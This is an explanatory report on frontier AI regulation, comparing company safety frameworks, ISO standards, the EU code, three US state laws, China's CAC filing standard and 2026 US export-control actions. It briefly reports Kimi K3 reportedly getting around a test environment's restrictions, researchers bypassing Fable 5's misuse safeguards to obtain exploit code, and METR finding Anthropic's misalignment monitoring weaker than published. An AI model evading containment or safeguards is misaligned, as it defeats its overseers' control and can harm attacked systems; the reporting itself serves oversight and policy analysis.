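In July 2025 OpenAI applied this rule to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI reported in its *ChatGPT agent system card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running automated monitors on its conversations. OpenAI itself had written the threshold, chosen the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

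Companies also differ in who makes and oversees these decisions. In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decided together whether certain measures were sufficient and shared their plans with the board. OpenAI had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee to oversee the work.

### How frameworks compare with ISO's risk standards

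Ziosi and colleagues based their comparison mainly on ISO 31000, a general guide to managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers the whole management system, of which risk management is only one part.

The frameworks were more specific about AI than ISO's standards, which call for a company to set criteria for judging risk but do not specify which abilities of an AI model should cause alarm. The frameworks' most important addition was the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer must act.

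Some frameworks also had triggers for more testing. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous capability and ran a deeper assessment only if it found them. Anthropic likewise did an initial assessment, then a more thorough one if needed. This saves effort when a company has many models and dangers to check. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found such triggers in general risk standards.

Google's framework also had testers give the model extra software and tools, so that the results would better reflect what a customer could build with it. The frameworks also covered safeguards specific to AI, such as filters against misuse and releasing a model in stages. Some provided for incident reports and stress tests by outsiders, which the general standards seldom mention.

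The frameworks were weaker on the reasoning behind all this. They had the following gaps:

- Most did not define risk, although ISO's standards do. OpenAI referred to "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline.
- They seldom gave reasons for their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the American government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials.
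- They did not explain how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm, or how the company combines the results of several tests.
- They mostly worked from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding new ones.
- Few described how the company would judge the risk left over once its safeguards were in place. Meta and Microsoft were exceptions.

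The missing link between tests and harm is probably the most serious of these. Suppose novices complete 40% of the steps in a laboratory exercise with a model's help and 25% without it. The developer can compare this result with its threshold, but to estimate the risk it would also need to know how many people want to make a weapon, how many of them could complete the remaining steps, and how many people the weapon might kill. Without such estimates, nobody can tell whether the second tier for biology is as dangerous as the second tier for cyberattacks.

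Developers have a reasonable excuse, because nobody has data on AI-assisted epidemics and a precise-looking estimate might be little better than a guess, while a company can at least measure what its model can do. The comparison also covers only what the companies published in 2025, and some may keep better records internally. But if a company publishes its guess along with its assumptions, outsiders can challenge them.

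The standards also have weaknesses. They are abstract, they predate the widespread use of general-purpose models, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. A company could follow ISO 31000 carefully and still set a reckless limit. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the standards' method with the frameworks' content.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. One is how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harm. Britain's nuclear industry, for example, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers instead use capability as a stand-in for risk. Capability shows that a harm is possible but gives little information about who might try to cause it. It also works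 badly for harms that do not depend on a model being very capable, such as violations of fundamental rights.

Marginal risk is also a problem because each company can choose its own baseline. It may compare its model with human experts, an earlier state of the world, its own previous model or a competitor's. If a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last one, the risk could more than double after eight models, even though each one passed. If competitors also measure themselves against one another, risk can rise across the whole industry in the same way, which Ziosi and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heating water.

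### The European code and three state laws

EU and American laws turn parts of this voluntary practice into duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers covered by the Act have the same duties whether or not they sign.

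California's was the first state law, and the other two borrowed heavily from it. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, compares all three laws and is the source for most of the American details in this table.

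| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who is covered | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
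| Main duties | A framework and a report on each model, both sent to the Commission's AI Office | A published framework and a public report with each new model | Same as California, plus registration | Same as California, plus registration |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
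| Outside check | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Yearly audit by a firm the developer hires |
| Highest penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Can an official stop a release? | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but does not approve it beforehand | No | Not on safety grounds, but operating unregistered is unlawful | Same as New York |

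Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer is unlikely to keep a separate framework for each state, so the strictest of the three laws could in practice apply nationwide.

The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Risks from information that is already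 publicly available in a similar form do not count.

The Illinois law requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers, security against theft, and response to incidents. It must also cover how the company incorporates national and international standards, which is one of the ten. A developer could therefore build its framework on ISO/IEC 42001, but it does not have to get a certificate.

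The framework must also address internal use, which several of the developers' ISO certificates do not clearly cover. New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This could matter a great deal if a company uses its most capable model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

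The incident rules require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the theft results in death or injury. By then the state could do little about the stolen copy. The European code calls for signatories to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

The largest companies already do much of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes that the major developers already publish frameworks, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model with the system card it would have published anyway. The main change is that a company can no longer quietly stop publishing, or publish a framework and ignore it.

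Staff who see a company ignoring its framework get some protection. In Illinois, an employee who works on the risk of serious incidents can report a danger to the state, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. PIP's quality director, who refused to approve the company's breast implants, could have used such a channel.

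New York and Illinois come closest to a licence with their registration rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and officials can ask for more information. But neither law lets officials refuse a complete statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a current statement is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a thousandth of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

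### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than the other states by requiring an audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Anthropic supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require that they be read on its premises and restrict note-taking.

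Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

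Under the Illinois law, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but developers still choose and pay their own auditors, as factories did under the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. The law does not assign auditors by lottery, pay them from a central fund or have a second team repeat a sample of their work. Publication may help a little, since these reports will be partly public, while Gujarat's went to the regulator.

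Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may have no auditing experience or be too close to the developers. The law requires "demonstrated competence" but not accreditation.

WTOP News reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected during the debate that the state would be requiring private firms to make highly subjective judgments. How subjective those judgments are will depend largely on how precisely the developer writes its framework. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a particular test it promised to run before every release, but has to decide what a promise of "appropriate" safeguards means. The law gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and breaking it can cost up to $1 million.

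### Whether a framework has to be good enough

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks all these laws omit the most important requirement, that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks of frontier AI. Haykel and Kimball argue in ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires this.

The criticism is correct for the three states. A developer could promise safeguards only for a model that can design a new pathogen with no human help, and comply with all three laws by testing for that ability and keeping its promise. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the laws require the company to describe and follow its thresholds but set no minimum for them.

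The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) say that it intends "to create more transparency" and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced that text with one close to California's. New York's new oversight office can make regulations. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions further reporting and publication requirements as one possibility, but more reporting would not set a safety limit.

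A developer can also weaken its framework. New York and Illinois require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and explain the change afterwards. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release. ARI argues that this is a practical worry because each of the three leading developers has already retreated from its safety commitments or found a way around them.

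The state laws put some indirect pressure on developers. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it cannot call a model safe when its own tests show otherwise. Once a framework is public, researchers and journalists can compare it with competitors' frameworks, and a company with an unusually lax threshold would have to defend it. People harmed by a model keep any existing right to sue. These checks depend on outsiders noticing a problem, and lawsuits come after the harm.

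ARI names only American state laws, and its criticism is too broad if it includes Europe. The AI Act obliges developers to mitigate systemic risks, and a developer that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it has an adequate alternative. Signatories promise to define what risk they will accept, justify that choice and leave a safety margin. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, which fills the largest gap in the voluntary frameworks. If the risk is unacceptable, they may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they have dealt with the risk.

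The European Commission can check a developer's answer by testing the model or appointing independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €300 million for refusing to comply. That would be 100 times a $3 million penalty if the euro and the dollar had equal value.

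European law requires a framework to be adequate but leaves the developer and the Commission to argue later over what "adequate" means. The code sets no limit comparable to aviation's one failure in a billion flight hours. The developer first proposes its own limit, as under ISO/IEC 42001 and the quality-management standard EN 18286. The Commission usually receives the report on a model at about the time the model goes on sale. Its enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to know how lenient a limit it would accept.

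### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Judging adequacy is difficult even for a capable, well-informed outsider. On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend).

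In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with this conclusion as its best guess. But it based this mostly on the limits of the models' abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. This reassurance may not last, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

METR could not confirm that Anthropic would have noticed if the risk had been higher. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence implied.

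That last finding is a good argument for giving auditors unredacted documents, as Illinois will. It also suggests that the redacted reports the public will get could be misleading, since a reader who had only Anthropic's public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did.

An Illinois auditor would have a narrower job than METR had. She would check whether Anthropic did what its framework promised, and she might find that it did even if all of METR's doubts remained. If she found a breach, the attorney general could sue for a penalty. If she found only that the company's methods would probably miss a dangerous model, she could report that in her assessment of its internal controls, but Anthropic would not have broken the law unless its framework had promised better methods.

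## China: registration of AI services against a national standard

China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can keep an AI service from the public because its model did badly in a safety test. The American state laws give no authority this power. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to file it with the CAC and assess it against a national standard with numerical pass marks. The pass marks mostly concern the content of the chatbot's answers, including political content, and none of them concerns whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

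### From a trained model to a public service

The legal basis for registration is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this phrase covers common chatbots and image generators.

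For the filing, Article 17 refers to a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Under that rule, a company only has to register within ten working days after its service starts. For generative AI, the CAC added a second, much harder procedure. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed this procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, still describes a "dual filing" requirement.

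A start-up that has trained a chatbot to plan holidays, for example, first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. It then assesses the model and the training data against the standard, or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with the user agreement, the list of blocked keywords, the test questions and the rules for the people who label the data. It also sets up test accounts so that officials or their contractors can question the chatbot before launch. If they are unhappy with the answers, the start-up adjusts the model and they test it again.

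The provincial office forwards the filing to the central CAC for approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a Wired article. Lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass on documents, but agreed that the procedure kept changing.

The process is easier for a company that only connects its product to a model someone else has already filed. The company registers with the local office and displays the model's name and filing number.

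### Registration on paper, a licence in practice

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagreed about whether this system amounted to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that lawyers had observed that many firms did not need a licence and only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

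The wording of the Interim Measures supports Zhang, since they refer to filing and mention permits only where another law requires one. But the practice Bit Wise describes supports Sheehan, because the CAC can hold up a launch and demand changes to the model. After launch, officials can make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. A licensing authority has these powers, but no article of the Interim Measures requires companies to wait for approval, so the arrangement is close to de facto licensing.

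### What the standard measures

About six months after the Interim Measures took effect, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the test as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. In 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a fuller version as a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect that November. It is a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, like the EU's harmonised standards. But according to its introduction it supports filing, and a company that ignored it would have little evidence to show the CAC.

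Both versions list the same 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

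The numerical tests are almost the same in both versions. These are the figures from 2025:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all the data | 98% acceptable |
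| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

To check its chatbot's answers by hand, the start-up first writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It needs at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and it can divide the remaining 870 among the risks as it likes. It then draws 1,000 questions at random, and staff read the chatbot's answers. If 70 answers contain any of the 31 risks, the pass rate is 93% and the chatbot passes.

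This result is an average, and the standard sets no minimum for any single risk. If the bank has only 20 questions on endangering people's health, the draw will include about ten of them. A chatbot that gave a harmful answer to all ten would lose one percentage point.

The two refusal tests are well designed because they penalize opposite errors. A chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the first but fail the second, which allows it to refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions it should answer. Those questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

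Much of the standard resembles a management-system standard. The company has to train the people who label its data, have different people check their work, name someone responsible for intellectual property, handle complaints and repeat its safety assessment after important updates. Unlike ISO's management-system standards, the Chinese standard also sets pass marks, so an assessor can find that the model falls short even when the company's records are in order.

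The company still writes the questions and marks the answers. The 2024 version required three signatures on an in-house assessment, including the legal representative's. It also let a company report that it did not meet a requirement if it explained why. The CAC's testing is therefore an important second check, like the repeat measurements by engineering colleges in Gujarat. Companies don't know exactly what the CAC will ask, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to come first.

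### Filings, delays and refusals

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These figures do not equal the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out.

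China had 64 registered generative AI services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Another 497 followed in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. So a check before launch has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing a large number of products.

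The check slows companies down. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that it usually takes two to five months, and that a company that fails and starts again may wait up to a year. The safety report alone runs to more than 100 pages. Vendors on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, offered to prepare the documents for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). Alibaba can easily afford that, but it is a real expense for a few students with a prototype. Some cities subsidize companies that have filed, which may offset part of the expense.

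Companies seem to be able to update a registered service more easily than they can register a new one. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to only one existing filing, so most companies that improved their models in those months evidently relied on their own reassessments.

Nobody outside the government knows how many services the CAC has rejected, because it publishes only the approvals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. But the vendors offer refunds after a rejection, which suggests that rejections do happen. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the filing. This count doesn't give a rejection rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have applied. Without information about rejections, outsiders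 also can't tell whether the review keeps dangerous services off the market or mainly improves companies' paperwork.

### What needs no filing

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any capability and use it internally indefinitely without filing, so the CAC's review does not address theft or accidents before release.

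The filing system also does not cover models released abroad. This is a large gap because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its list of export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 of them and require a licence to export the other 26. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the draft became final. It is unclear what counts as exporting a model. In recent years the list has mainly given China leverage over other countries, so an export licence would not necessarily involve a safety test.

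### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

The 2024 version of the standard mentioned some of the severe risks that worry frontier developers. It advised companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these risks, and the 2025 version dropped the passage. A chatbot that explained how to grow a dangerous virus might still fail a question on national security or people's health, but the company doesn't have to include a question about viruses. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese regulators have hardly reacted to leading Chinese developers' weak results in tests for such dangers.

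Official guidance covers frontier risks more fully. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-binding government framework, updated in September 2025, that covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies promised to assess the safety of their models before release, and a 2025 update of these commitments added misuse "in frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results.

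In 2026 the government began writing more specific rules, mostly for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May, three government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to improve at detecting and blocking improper behaviour (The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, a senior CAC official warned about frontier models getting around such restrictions and attacking real systems.

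NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports that the government is speeding up research into a broader AI law. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports a third version of the government's safety framework in September, extended to agents and open-source models. Chinese authorities are also building a safety benchmark for large models, though the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and false answers.

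None of these steps has yet added a test for biological weapons or loss of control to the filing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose contributors include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. The recommendation is not binding, but such testing would fit well into the existing procedure.

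### A standard with an authority behind it

In China, a technical standard sets the test for AI services, and the CAC can in practice block a release on safety grounds, which officials in the American states cannot do. The standard also sets some of the limits that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company. The test is easy to update because the standards committee can change it without waiting for a new law.

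Zhang and colleagues want to use this structure for catastrophic risks, and recommend that regulators require tests for them and oblige frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. The committee could not do this just by adding questions about viruses to the existing bank, because a 90% pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be acceptable for rude or biased remarks, but one useful answer could be enough for someone who wants to start an epidemic. Loss of control is even harder to test with a list of questions, because the danger comes from what a model does when it has tools and time. The government would also have to change the Interim Measures, as well as the standard, to cover internal use.

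The Chinese case also shows that a regulator with the power to refuse registration can use it to censor. The CAC can use the same procedure to block a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and one that explains what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. It publishes no refusals, so the public can't tell which kind it has blocked. A government that wanted the safety test without the censorship would have to limit the grounds for refusal by law, publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

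## The United States in 2026: control of model releases without a licensing law

Chinese companies know in advance that they need the regulator's consent before launching a chatbot. In the United States, no federal law requires approval for an AI model, but in June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, and OpenAI postponed the public launch of a new one at the government's request.

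### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic at first offered it only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the announcement prompted President Trump's executive order on AI security.

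Trump had planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He signed a narrower version on 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough on the benchmark to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners get the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted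 partners" who receive it early.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause does not remove any power the government already has, and section 5 preserves the existing legal authority of every agency. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers.

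### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they obtained a list of software vulnerabilities and code showing how to exploit one of them.

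On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The rule applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

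The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that it had received only verbal evidence.

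Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published no test of its own supporting the more alarming account.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose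 the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first issuing a public rule. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

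Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat such use as a release of the technology. BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

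A foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This happens, and Anthropic has complained about it. The government could cite this copying in its answer, but the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export.

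The order's worldwide reach is also hard to justify. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet the order covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the stated fear some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement this broad. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible, partly because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

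Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later, so their legality may remain unsettled. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally removed a Biden-era export control on model weights in November, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The removal does not stop BIS from sending another company a letter.

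### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It also reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

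OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners got access and that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government was approving them customer by customer. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. That night OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later. A White House official rejected the source's description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide on releases and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

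OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after the preview began, while a filing in China usually takes two to five months.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The Croatian news site tportal, drawing on Axios, reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that only developers who need the criteria for covered models will receive them. An official added that the White House would not necessarily publish even the unclassified parts.

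Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hacker could learn from them which attacks worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to how long a review may take or who makes the decision.

The secrecy also affects competition. Smaller companies have to guess what the large ones have read, and open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release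 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

OpenAI submitted its next major model, Astra, for review, and Altman called the process productive. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a review took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many later models were reviewed.

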